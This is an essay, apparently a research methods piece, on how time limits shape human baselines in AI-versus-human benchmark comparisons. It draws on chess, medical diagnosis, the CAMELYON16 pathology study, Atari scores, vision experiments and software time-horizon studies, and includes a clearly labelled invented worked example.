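
The result that best fits the recognition account comes from a 1988 study by Calderwood, Klein and Crandall, who compared masters with class B players (ordinary tournament players) in regular and blitz games. Grandmasters rated the quality of the moves without a computer. Move quality fell less in blitz for the masters than for the class B players, as the researchers had predicted.

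However, Gobet reports that critics noticed the ratings did not distinguish masters from class B players in the regular games. Masters beat class B players very reliably at regular speed, so the ratings must have missed much of what makes a master's moves better. They could easily also have missed a drop in the quality of masters' moves in blitz.

Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, tested how well blitz results predict a player's rating. In three samples of blitz tournaments, where players had less than 5 percent of the normal time, results accounted for up to 81 percent of the variance in ratings (a correlation of 0.9). Burns took this as evidence that fast processes such as recognition account for much of the difference in skill between players.

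The strong correlation shows how well blitz results rank players, but it doesn't measure how much worse they play in blitz. The argument also depends on blitz leaving little time to look ahead. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) disputes this and adds that stronger players calculate more accurately. If that is right, blitz may predict ratings well partly because it tests the same calculation skills as slower games.

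Burns also found that differences in skill between players shrink in blitz, though less so among stronger players. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas got a similar result in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007), using games from an online chess server and world championship matches. Differences in rating predicted the winner less well when players had less time. Van Harreveld and colleagues concluded that slow processes such as search matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones.

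This is some evidence for the search account, but the stronger player would win less often even if time pressure made both players' moves worse by the same amount. Hurried players make more mistakes, which gives luck a larger part in the outcome.

In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) measured errors directly by using chess positions with at most six pieces. Computers have solved these positions completely, so we can be certain whether a move throws away a win or a draw. Their larger collection contained 24.6 million decisions in such positions by amateurs on an online server. To analyze the effect of time, they used only games in which each player had three minutes for the whole game.

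Having more time left on the clock reduced the error rate by a larger proportion for higher-rated players than for lower-rated ones, so by this measure time pressure hurt stronger players more. This was not an experiment. The players managed their own clocks, and those who ran short of time may have differed in other ways. But Anderson and colleagues compared positions that were about equally dangerous, which rules out the explanation that players short of time made more errors because they faced more dangerous ones.

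Whether a time limit appears to hurt experts more than weaker players can depend on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of errors. Suppose that extra time cuts a weak player's error rate from 20 percent to 16 percent and a strong player's from 5 percent to 3 percent. The weak player's score rises by four points and the strong player's by two, but the strong player eliminates 40 percent of their errors and the weak player only 20 percent. The time limit therefore seems to hurt the strong player less in points but more in proportion. This difference in measurement may explain some of the disagreement in the literature. Points are usually the more relevant measure for comparing people with machines, because benchmarks report scores in points. Near the top of the scale, though, where the best systems and the best people may both make few errors, the proportion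 can be more informative.

### How much the best players lose

A human baseline needs an estimate of how much time pressure lowers performance. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) studied Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, in matches against national teams. Kasparov played four to eight opponents at the same time, so he had much less time for each move than in a tournament. Gobet and Simon found that he played only slightly worse than usual, and concluded that recognizing patterns matters more than looking ahead.

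Kasparov's performance dropped by about 100 points on chess's Elo rating scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64 percent against them. Van Harreveld and colleagues doubt that Kasparov would have called this drop slight. It would have taken him from first in the world to about tenth at the time, and to about 60th by 2007. After adding four more matches, Gobet gives Kasparov's median performance as 2682, but half of the matches fell outside a range of about 200 points. The estimate of the loss is therefore rough, and it comes from a single, very unusual player.

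Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a larger sample in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*. They used a chess program to find blunders by the same 23 grandmasters in hundreds of classical and rapid games. A blunder was generally a move at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice (chess programs measure advantage in pawns). The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid games, about 36 percent more. In 45-move games, that is roughly one blunder every four or five classical games and every three rapid games.

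Chabris and Hearst called the increase in blunders substantial. Gobet replied that it amounted to fewer than two extra blunders per 1,000 moves, even though the players had less than a sixth of the time. He argued that if search were the key to their skill, cutting it so severely should have hurt their play more.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of positions a player has to consider multiplies with every move ahead. With a sixth of the time, a player who considers three possibilities at each turn loses less than two turns of depth. A modest increase in blunders is therefore compatible with either account. Gobet's other objections are stronger. A program that looks for blunders misses the small inaccuracies that decide many games between top players, so the count may understate how much worse they played. A few players may also have made most of the blunders. Since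 Chabris and Hearst had no weaker players for comparison, their results can't show whether time pressure hurts grandmasters less than other people.

Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, re-examined the rapid games with a stronger program and found slightly more blunders, 7.21 per 1,000 moves. In rapid games from the same tournament between 2002 and 2007, the rate was 5.84, about a fifth lower. Their preferred explanation is that the World Chess Federation shortened the time limits in most tournaments from 2000, so leading players had to learn to play well at a faster pace.

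The later players also had higher ratings, which Jeremic and colleagues attribute mostly to a general rise in ratings. They may be wrong, but if the players had simply become stronger, one might expect their blindfold games, in which they cannot see the pieces, to have improved too. Blindfold games at the same tournaments did not improve significantly. If practice is the explanation, how much a time limit hurts performance depends partly on whether experts are used to working at that pace. A benchmark that gives mathematicians ten minutes per problem requires a kind of work that many of them have not done since they were students.

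### First thoughts and second thoughts

Another way to measure the effect of time is to compare an expert's immediate answer with the one they give after more thought. In 2012, Moxley and colleagues did this with chess problems that had a clear best move, using a chess program to judge the move players first preferred and the one they chose after deliberating. Experts and weaker players both improved significantly, on easy problems as well as hard ones. eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012) cited the study against the suggestion in Malcolm Gladwell's *Blink* that people are sometimes better off relying on intuition than thinking.

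Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, came to a different conclusion about the very best players, finding that the study's ten masters, whose average rating was 2506, did not choose better moves when given extra time. Players just below master level did improve. The 34 participants had 15 seconds to choose a move in each of four positions, 45 seconds to note other candidates, and then four minutes to calculate and make a final choice. Two grandmasters, using a chess program, scored the moves from 1 to 5.

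The result is suggestive, but ten people and four positions are not enough to rule out a moderate benefit. The choice of positions may matter more than the small sample size. Medvegy and colleagues deliberately chose positions with several reasonable moves, whereas Moxley and colleagues used problems with one clear answer. A master's first idea is likely to be good enough when several moves are good, but less likely to be right when only one works. Most benchmark questions have one accepted answer, so they are closer to Moxley's problems.

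Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the procedure with 92 weaker players, using the same four positions. Two positions called for tactics (immediate threats and forced sequences) and two for long-term strategy. On the experts' scale, the average rating of the players' moves rose from 2.32 after 15 seconds to 2.93 with more time. It rose from 2.22 to 3.11 in the tactical positions, but only from 2.41 to 2.75 in the strategic ones. Players named their first move as the best in just 37 percent of cases.

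The larger gain from extra time in tactical positions may be due to chance, since Raab and colleagues found no significant effects when they analysed the gains directly. Still, a larger gain would make sense, because a player can check a forced sequence step by step. The 2022 study's finding that less skilled players were especially vulnerable in tactical positions under time pressure is consistent with this.

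### Doctors in a hurry

The best-known medical experiments seem to have produced conflicting results on whether hurrying affects diagnostic accuracy. In 2014 Norman, Sherbino and colleagues published *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors*, a study of 204 second-year residents, who are qualified doctors still in specialist training, at three Canadian medical schools. Each resident diagnosed 20 written cases on a computer. The researchers told those tested in 2010 to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and those tested in 2011 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The first group averaged 69 seconds per case and the second 89 seconds. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 44.5 and 45.0 percent.

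ALQahtani, Rotgans and colleagues found a large effect two years later, in *Does Time Pressure Have a Negative Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy?* They randomly assigned about forty senior residents in internal medicine in Saudi Arabia to diagnose eight written cases with or without time pressure. Those under pressure repeatedly saw a message that they were behind schedule. They averaged 96 seconds per case and an accuracy score of 0.33, compared with 152 seconds and 0.51 for the others.

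In a small 2015 study, Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. The radiologists missed something important in 10 percent of the scans they read at normal speed and 26.6 percent of those they read quickly.

These studies differ most obviously in how much time people lost. Norman's hurried residents spent about 22 percent less time than the careful ones, ALQahtani's spent about 37 percent less, and the radiologists about half. Performance suffered more as the time lost increased. Three studies with different tasks can't establish a curve, but it's plausible that doctors could lose a fifth of their time with little effect on their performance, but not much more than that. Anderson and colleagues found a similar pattern in the amateur chess games, where the error rate was nearly flat as long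 as a player had more than about ten seconds left, and rose sharply below that.

The kind of pressure also differed. Norman's residents were told to work quickly but had no deadline, so they could still slow down when a case puzzled them and save time on the ones they recognised. People can't do this as freely when they have to keep to a schedule. Being told they are behind may also worry doctors, who may then think less clearly even with the same amount of time. ALQahtani's experiment cannot separate the effect of worry from the effect of having less time.

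Differences in difficulty are a less convincing explanation, because the residents in the two studies got similar scores without time pressure, 45 and 51 percent. Still, an extra minute won't help a doctor who has never learned about a disease, but it may help one who knows the disease find a laboratory result they overlooked. More of Norman's cases may have involved diseases the residents didn't know, though we can't tell from the overall scores.

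Neither study of residents compared them with more experienced doctors, so they don't show whether time pressure hurts experts less. The study of Canadian residents is also weaker than its size suggests, because the two groups came from different years and the researchers did not randomly assign residents to them. It is still good evidence that telling people to be careful does little by itself, but it gives little reason to think a strict time limit would be harmless.

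In the same study, the residents took about 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong than on those they got right. Anderson and colleagues likewise found more blunders among moves that players had thought about for longer, even in the same position. People spend longer when they don't know what to do, and they are then more likely to be wrong, so these results don't show that longer thinking causes errors. The residents and players might have done even worse with less time. We therefore can't tell from records of how long baseliners took how much a time limit would have lowered their scores.

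### Where expertise needs no time

Experts do very well on some tasks without deliberating. Dane, Rockmann and Pratt (2012), in *When should I trust my gut?*, ran two laboratory studies, one on judging basketball and one on telling genuine designer handbags from fakes. In both, intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the subject well than among those who did not. The researchers chose tasks that are hard to break down into steps. Someone who has handled many real handbags may notice that a fake looks wrong without being able to say why, and listing reasons may even draw attention to the wrong features.

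These participants were not professionals at work, and comparable evidence on experts who write software or do research is harder to find. On RE-Bench, human experts overtook the AI agents only when both had many more hours. That result is at least consistent with a large role for slow work, such as running experiments whose results experts can't know by recognition alone.

Overall, the evidence supports a mixture of the two accounts. Recognition explains why experts can play respectable chess at a few seconds a move, and why a hurried grandmaster still beats an unhurried amateur. But extra time still helps experts, as the grandmasters' blunders and Moxley's experiment show. There is some evidence that time pressure hurts experts less than others when researchers count points or use coarse ratings, but little when they look at game results or the proportion of errors. A time limit can therefore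 distort a baseline even when the participants are experts.

### Signs that a limit will cost experts most

A time limit is likely to hurt experts most when they have to work out the answer instead of recognising it, as in chess tactics, long calculations and debugging. In these tasks, an expert may have a good first idea and still need time to find the flaw in it. If experts often change their first answer after checking, a limit that prevents checking will lower their scores considerably.

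People learn to recognise patterns only when the same signs keep leading to the same outcomes and they find out whether their judgements were right. Benchmark makers often write unusual new problems so that AI models cannot have seen the answers in training. This is sensible, but it deprives human experts of familiar patterns and makes them rely more on slow reasoning. An expert's speed in ordinary work may therefore be a poor guide to the time they need on the benchmark.

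Some tasks take time because there is a lot to look at. A radiologist can recognise a tumour instantly, but only after looking at the part of the scan that contains it, and the same is true of the pathologists and their lymph-node slides. Reviewing long contracts and large programs probably takes time for the same reason. For such tasks, researchers should check whether an expert could look through all the material within the time limit.

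A low score does not reliably indicate that more time would help. Anderson and colleagues measured the danger of a chess position by the share of legal moves that were blunders. A 20-percentage-point increase in this share raised the error rate more than a 600-point drop in the player's rating did, which is an enormous difference in skill. Yet extra time reduced errors by a somewhat smaller proportion in the more dangerous positions. Similarly, a benchmark of obscure facts can be extremely hard for experts even though extra time would not help them, at least if they cannot look anything up.

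Researchers who are unsure about a time limit can use the method from the chess experiments and ask a few experts for a provisional answer at the proposed limit, then let them continue and give a final one. The difference between the two scores is a rough estimate of how much the limit would lower experts' scores. It may be too high, since people who know they can revise an answer have less reason to make the first one good. But if the scores still hardly differ, a longer limit is probably not worth paying for.

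## Setting the time limit

CAMELYON16, a competition to find breast cancer in lymph-node slides, tested pathologists with and without a time limit. The results show how much the time limit can change a comparison with machines.

Breast cancer often spreads first to the lymph nodes in the armpit, so pathologists examine thin slices of these nodes to see how far it has spread. The competition's organisers gave teams 270 digitised slides for training, then tested their 32 algorithms on another 129, 49 of which contained cancer. For slides that were difficult or looked free of cancer, they determined the right answer using an extra stain that makes tumour cells stand out.

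Eleven pathologists from the Netherlands read the same 129 slides without the extra stain. The organisers planned a two-hour session but let everyone finish, with no penalty for running over. The pathologists took between 72 minutes and three hours, with a median of 120 minutes, or about 56 seconds per slide. Another pathologist, who had no time limit, took about 30 hours, or 14 minutes per slide.

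Each pathologist rated every slide on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely tumour", and each algorithm gave it a score between 0 and 1. To turn such ratings into diagnoses, one has to choose a cut-off and call every slide at or above it cancerous. A low cut-off catches more of the cancer but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of cancerous slides caught (the sensitivity) against the share of clean slides wrongly flagged, for every possible cut-off. The area under this curve, or AUC, sums up how well the ratings separate the two kinds of slide. If *s*<sub>+</sub> is the rating of a randomly chosen cancerous slide and *s*<sub>−</sub> the rating of a randomly chosen clean one, then

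AUC = *P*(*s*<sub>+</sub> > *s*<sub>−</sub>) + ½ *P*(*s*<sub>+</sub> = *s*<sub>−</sub>)

In words, it is the probability that the cancerous slide gets the higher rating, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With 49 cancerous slides and 80 clean ones there are 3,920 possible pairs, so an AUC can also be read as a number of pairs in the wrong order:

| Reader | Time per slide | AUC | Pairs in the wrong order |
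|---|---|---|---|
| 11 pathologists, two-hour session (average) | 56 seconds | 0.810 | about 745 |
| 1 pathologist, no limit | 14 minutes | 0.966 | about 133 |
| Five best algorithms (average) | not recorded | 0.960 | about 157 |
| Best algorithm | not recorded | 0.994 | about 24 |

Fifteen of the 32 algorithms had a higher AUC than the average pathologist in the two-hour session, seven by a statistically significant margin. Only two had a higher AUC than the pathologist who had no time limit, and the organisers described even the best algorithm as comparable to that pathologist.

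### What the pathologists missed

The pathologists in the two-hour session caught only 62.8 percent of the cancerous slides, while the pathologist without a time limit caught 93.8 percent. Their false alarm rates were almost the same. The pathologists in the two-hour session correctly cleared 98.5 percent of the clean slides, compared with 98.7 percent for the pathologist without a limit.

Nearly all the cancer the pathologists missed was small. In 22 of the cancerous slides, the largest tumour deposit was at least 2 millimetres across, and the pathologists caught 92.9 percent of these. The other 27 had only micrometastases, which are between 0.2 and 2 millimetres across, and the pathologists caught 38.3 percent of those. On average, each pathologist missed about 18 cancerous slides, about 17 of which had only micrometastases. Even the best of the eleven missed ten of the 27. The pathologist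 who had no time limit missed only three cancerous slides in total. This is what we would expect if the panel could recognise a tumour well enough but did not have time to search the whole slide.

The organisers reasonably argued that a test without a time limit would not fairly measure routine diagnosis, since no hospital could spend 30 hours on 129 slides. Two hours had seemed realistic in preliminary experiments with four pathologists. They intended the panel as a routine baseline and the other pathologist as an upper limit on what a person can see in an ordinary slide.

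The panel lacked some of what pathologists have in routine practice, though. Pathologists usually examine several sections of each node, and in the Netherlands they must use the extra stain when the ordinary slide looks clean. That stain would probably have revealed many of the micrometastases the panel missed. A pathologist who knows that another check will follow also has less reason to spend a long time on a slide. The organisers acknowledged that pathologists elsewhere may work at a different pace and that more time might have made the panel more accurate.

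We cannot attribute the whole gap between 0.810 and 0.966 to time. The higher figure comes from one pathologist, who may have been better than average, although the best of the eleven on the panel reached only 0.884. This pathologist viewed digital images on a screen, while the panel viewed glass slides through a microscope. The pathologist also had to mark every tumour deposit, which took up part of the 30 hours and may have encouraged a more thorough search. To isolate the effect of time, the organisers could have asked the same eleven pathologists to read the slides again some months later, with the same microscopes and no limit.

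In 2018 Steiner and colleagues timed six pathologists reading 70 digitised lymph-node slides with and without help from an algorithm. Unaided, they caught 83 percent of the micrometastases and took about two minutes per slide. With the algorithm's help, they caught 91 percent in about half the time. The slides differed from those in the CAMELYON16 session, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the unaided results suggest that pathologists may need only about another minute per slide, rather than another 13, to catch much of what they miss at 56 seconds.

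### Human level on Atari games

In 2015 the AI company DeepMind reported that a program called DQN had reached human level on many Atari video games. The human was a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours and then played it for at most five minutes at a time. For years afterwards, researchers measured their own programs against the tester's scores, using the formula

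normalised score = 100 × (program − random play) / (tester − random play)

A program that does no better than pressing buttons at random gets 0 percent, and one that equals the tester gets 100 percent.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, called the tester's scores a "beginner" baseline and compared them with the world records. The median record was 4,400 percent on the same scale, so on half the games the record holder had beaten random play by at least 44 times as much as the tester had. Rainbow, a leading program at the time, had a median of about 200 percent, which was "superhuman" by the usual measure but far below the scores of the best human players.

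Most recent studies stopped each game after 30 minutes, and one widely used set of guidelines stopped it after five. On easy games such as Atlantis, a good program never loses, so its score depends mainly on how long it is allowed to play. Its score after 30 minutes is about six times its score after five. Several programs had almost identical scores on such games because they had all run out of time. The limits also made it unfair to compare programs with the record holders, who had played for several hours.

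Toromanoff and colleagues therefore removed it. They then found that a bug could leave some games running forever without any points being scored, so they ended a game after five minutes without points. With the world record as 100 percent, Rainbow's results were as follows:

| Limit on each game | Median score | Games above the record, of 58 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 1 |
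| None | 2.83% | 3 |

Removing the limit helped the program slightly. The verdict changed because the human scores now came from devoted players who had spent far more time playing. A world record is the right comparison for a claim about the best human, but it is a poor guide to how ordinary players perform. The tester's scores support only a claim about someone who has just learned the game.

In 2020 a program called Agent57 outscored the human tester on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argued that such programs were still far from superhuman, partly because they compared poorly with human world records and partly because they learned much less efficiently than people do.

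### Images shown for a fraction of a second

Researchers sometimes have good reason to choose a limit that makes people perform badly. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether small image alterations designed to fool a classifier, for example into mistaking a cat for a dog, influence human vision at all. People with unlimited viewing time generally still see a cat, so the researchers showed each image to their 38 participants for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns to interrupt further processing in the brain.

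The researchers chose such a short time for two reasons. People make some mistakes at that speed even on unaltered images, so a small influence shows up as a change in accuracy. A brief glimpse is also thought to limit feedback between brain areas, which makes human vision more like the study's classifiers, in which information flows in only one direction. The participants did make more mistakes on the altered images. They made fewer when the researchers turned the same alterations upside down before adding them, so poorer image quality alone doesn't explain the mistakes.

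This limit suits the claim, which is about the first moments of seeing, as the words "time-limited humans" in the title make clear. Shortening the finding to "these images fool people" would make it a different claim, for which the experiment is poor evidence. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, later gave people unlimited time to compare two altered versions of one picture and choose which looked more like, for example, a cat. Their choices matched the classifiers' slightly but consistently more often than chance. The alterations therefore still influence people without a time limit, though much less than they influence machines.

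For a claim about who is better at recognising objects, a brief glimpse can be seriously misleading. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, showed people computer-generated objects either upright or turned to an odd angle, and asked them to choose between two names. All 24 participants did the task with unlimited time, and each also did it with a limit of either 40 or 150 milliseconds. Their accuracy was:

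| Viewing time | Upright objects | Objects in unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| Unlimited (about 2 seconds on average) | 98.0% | 98.9% |

On the unusual poses, five specialised vision networks averaged 67.1 percent, close to the score of people given 40 milliseconds. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 84.8 percent, better than people given 40 milliseconds but worse than people given 150. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7 percent, about the same as people with unlimited time. A researcher who had tested people only at 40 milliseconds would have called both GPT-4o and Gemini superhuman and missed that only Gemini matched people with unlimited time.

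About half of the unusual poses had already fooled another network, which put the machines at some disadvantage. But Ollikka and colleagues found much the same pattern on the remaining poses, where people with unlimited time still did far better than the specialised networks.

Ollikka and colleagues chose the two short viewing times from pilot tests, which suggested that accuracy would fall between chance and perfect. That is a good way to study how accuracy depends on time, but it guarantees that people will look fallible. They also point out that a well-known 2021 study that found networks catching up with people on distorted images showed people each image for only 200 milliseconds. That study used different distortions, such as blur and changes of colour, so it isn't clear how much the time limit affected its result.

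How much a time limit lowers human accuracy also depends on the difficulty of the items. At 150 milliseconds, accuracy did not drop for upright objects but fell by about ten percentage points for objects in unusual poses. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) reports another recognition task, in which people who saw an image for 100 milliseconds were 92 percent as accurate as people who saw it for two seconds. A researcher who tests a limit only on easy items may therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless for the whole benchmark.

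### Getting from the claim to a limit

The best evidence for a routine limit is a record of how long people spend on such work, including their usual checks. If no record exists, a few practitioners can try the tasks at their normal pace, as the four pathologists did. For a best-effort baseline, researchers must set the limit by testing when more time stops raising the score.

A time limit can also be set to match the machine's speed. *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of long research tasks on the web, gave five people 12 minutes per task because AI agents typically took about that long. The people tried 50 tasks and fully solved none. They got 22 percent of the available credit, averaged over five levels of difficulty, while a research agent based on OpenAI's model o3 got 31 percent on the benchmark. Other people had written the reference answers, usually in sessions of one to two hours. The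 12-minute result is evidence that this agent gets further than people in 12 minutes, but not that it is better at web research.

*VeriWeb* says as much, and estimates that people would score close to 100 percent without a limit because people wrote the answers. That is weak evidence, since the writers had a list of steps to follow and reviewers sent back work that fell short. Measuring performance without a limit would require giving new people the tasks without the steps, and as much time as they wanted.

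Once researchers have a limit in mind, they should run a pilot in which a few people similar to the intended baseliners attempt a sample of the tasks, including hard ones, with no time limit. They should then base the limit on the slower attempts, because a limit equal to the average time will cut off or hurry a large share of the participants. Asking for a provisional answer at the proposed limit, as in the chess experiments, gives a first estimate of how much the limit would lower performance.

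Even a limit that nearly everyone can meet may lower scores, as it did for Gonthier's students, who hurried despite having plenty of time. For a best-effort baseline, it may therefore be better to set no fixed limit and end an attempt when progress stops, as the Atari rule does after five minutes without points. An attempt at a programming task might end after several hours without an improvement in the score, or when the participant judges that further work would not help.

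Participants need to know about any time limit because people plan their work around it. AI agents do this too. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped sooner when told it had less time, even though no run came close to using up its allowance. Similarly, two groups of people who both work for three hours may do different work if one expected to have four hours and the other forty.

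Researchers should also log the time spent on each item. A total for the session, such as the 120 minutes in CAMELYON16, cannot show whether people skimmed some slides and studied others, or sped up towards the end. Researchers should also decide in advance what counts as working time. A participant whose task is to train an AI model may leave it running for eight hours overnight, and counting those hours could double the apparent length of the task.

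### Scores at several points in time

The most informative human baseline is a curve that shows how the score rises with time. *PaperBench* (2025), in which the task is to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper from scratch, is one of the few benchmarks to have one. Eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning worked on four papers, with three independent attempts at each. They worked part-time over up to four weeks and kept timesheets, which included the hours when experiments ran unattended. *PaperBench* graded saved copies of their work from various points in that time, and did the same for o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, which ran for 36 hours.

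The o1 model was ahead at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour. The people made slow progress in the early hours, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and took the lead after 24 hours. AI agents had at most 12 hours in the main experiment. If the people had had the same limit, o1 would have scored higher than they did.

The later part of the human curve probably overstates how far a typical participant would have got, because only the best of the three attempts at each paper continued after the first week. Newer models may also keep improving for much longer than o1 did, so the result may not apply to them.

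Scoring saved copies of people's work produces a curve with fewer participants, because each person contributes a score at every point. But the early part of the curve probably understates what people can do in a short time, because someone who expects to have 40 hours may have nothing that runs after four. Rescoring untimed attempts has the same problem.

The alternative is to set several deadlines and tell people which one applies. *SATBench* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2022) did this with 148 people who sorted pictures into 16 categories. A beep sounded 500 to 1,500 milliseconds after each picture appeared, and people had to answer at the beep. Each of the five delays had its own block of about 200 pictures, so people could get used to the pace. Accuracy rose steadily with the time allowed.

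Subramanian and colleagues considered the simpler method of letting people answer when they liked and then sorting the answers into fast and slow. They rejected it because people take longer over harder pictures. The records of the chess players and residents have the same problem. Fixed deadlines keep the difficulty about the same at every point on the curve.

Testing several deadlines is expensive for tasks that take hours, because each deadline needs its own participants or its own tasks. Somebody who has solved a task can't attempt it afresh with a different limit. Scores usually rise quickly at first and then level off, so it makes sense to double the deadline each time, for example one, two, four and eight hours, instead of spacing the deadlines evenly.

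If even that costs too much, two points may be enough. Researchers can randomly assign baseliners to a routine arm or a best-effort arm, with the same tasks, equipment and scoring in both. CAMELYON16 came close to this design, but it had only one person in the second arm and the arms used different equipment, so it could not show how much of the difference in results was due to time.

### A worked example

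All the numbers in this example are invented. Researchers want to compare an AI model with professional data analysts on a set of data-analysis tasks. They randomly assign analysts to six groups with different deadlines and run the model with the same six limits. The percentages of tasks solved are:

| Time per task | Analysts | Model | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 12 | 48 | Model, by 36 |
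| 30 minutes | 25 | 53 | Model, by 28 |
| 1 hour | 41 | 56 | Model, by 15 |
| 2 hours | 56 | 58 | Model, by 2 |
| 4 hours | 68 | 59 | Analysts, by 9 |
| 8 hours | 74 | 59 | Analysts, by 15 |

The curves cross somewhere between two and four hours. If the gap changes steadily each time the limit doubles, the crossing point can be estimated from the model's lead at two hours (2 points) and the analysts' lead at four hours (9 points):

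*t* = 2 × 2<sup>2/(2 + 9)</sup> ≈ 2.27 hours

The model and the analysts tie at a time limit of about 2 hours and 16 minutes. With the same people, model and tasks, the model wins if the limit is shorter and the analysts win if it is longer.

The claim determines which row to use. If analysts normally spend an hour on such a task, the routine baseline is 41 percent and the model beats it by 15 points. If the claim is about analysts at their best, the eight-hour row is the closest available, and the model loses by 15 points. Even that row probably understates what analysts can do, because going from four hours to eight still raised their score by 6 points. The researchers should give at least a few people 16 hours before calling it a best-effort baseline. A two-hour limit, perhaps chosen for convenience, would show an apparent tie without measuring either routine or best-effort performance.

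The exact crossing point is uncertain. If each difference in the table has a margin of error of 6 points either way, the model is clearly ahead at one hour and the analysts are clearly ahead at four, but the data can't show who is ahead at two.

A stronger model might remove the crossing. If its score were 20 points higher in every row, it would lead by 56 points at 15 minutes and by 5 points at eight hours. Within the range tested, the time limit would then affect only the size of the lead, which at eight hours would be within the margin of error. The limit can also affect which of two AI systems scores higher. In *Bench the Weights* (2026), where agents repair damaged neural networks, Gemini 4 Neon overtook GPT-6.2 Sol when the limit rose to two hours.

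Anyone who saw the table before choosing a time limit could pick one that made either the humans or the AI win. Researchers should therefore write down their claim and the row that will test it before they collect the main data. They should also publish the other rows.

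## Choosing the people and combining their scores

The worked example called its participants "professional data analysts". In a real study, researchers would have to define that phrase precisely enough to decide, for example, whether a student with two years of paid analysis work qualifies. They would also have to decide how to combine the scores. If six analysts score between 40 and 90 percent, the "human score" could be their average score, the highest score, or the share of tasks that at least one of them solved.

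The human reference can vary even within one study. *VISTA* (2026) compares a visual reasoning system with people on three benchmarks. The human reference is a novice player on one, the median score of people recruited online on another, and the average accuracy of 16 adults with university degrees on the third. *VISTA* explains these differences in an appendix.

Researchers can screen for expertise by checking credentials or by giving a test. The research organisation Epoch AI required evidence of exceptional ability for its 2025 mathematics competition, discussed below, such as a doctorate or a strong record in student competitions. A short qualifying test is more direct, but its questions must not count towards the baseline. Suppose 100 equally able people take a 20-question test and each has a 60 percent chance on every question. By luck alone, the top ten will average nearly 80 percent.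 If researchers keep those ten and report the same scores, the baseline will be almost 20 points too high, because the ten would average only about 60 percent on new questions.

### Contractors and maintainers

Two equally skilled people can take very different amounts of time to finish a task if one of them already knows the project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) measured how large this difference can be. The paper introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. Slower people make the tasks count as longer, which lengthens the model's horizon.

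Most of the people METR timed were contractors with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. For this comparison, contractors also tried to fix issues from one of METR's own code repositories, which its maintainers had already fixed as part of their work. There were five issues, one of which covered two separate jobs, making six tasks. METR has contractor times for only four of them:

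| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1.0 | 16 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| 9, first part | 235 min | none | none | none |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (slight variant) | 1.0 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 min | none | none | none |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 |

Maintainers graded the solutions. A score of 1.0 meant they could accept the work as it stood, 0.75 meant it had only trivial flaws, and 0.25 meant it needed changes first.

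Kwa and colleagues say in summary that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The low end comes from issue 8, where the contractor's solution was not good enough to accept. An acceptable solution would have taken longer than 113 minutes, so the true ratio for that issue is higher. On the three issues that contractors solved, they took 14 to 19 times as long.

These ratios may not apply to longer tasks. The contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers on the four issues, a fairly steady difference. They may have needed an hour or so to learn the project, however small the job was. If knowing the project makes people 5 to 18 times as fast, a job that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer between 27 and 96 minutes. If it saves a fixed hour and a half, the same job would take the maintainer six and a half hours. Four issues are too few to show which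 is right, and no contractor attempted the one long task.

A second small check supports the view that unfamiliarity with the code adds a fixed amount of time. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from open-source projects, includes estimates of how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. Contractors attempted four issues estimated at under 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. On two issues estimated at one to four hours, they took two to three hours, which is within the estimated range.

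The choice of people can change how fast AI appears to progress. On SWE-bench Verified, the time horizons of models released up to 2024 doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the estimates of how long people need to fix each SWE-bench issue may be partly responsible. If those estimates are too short for the easy issues, the weaker, earlier models look worse than they were, and later improvement looks faster than it was.

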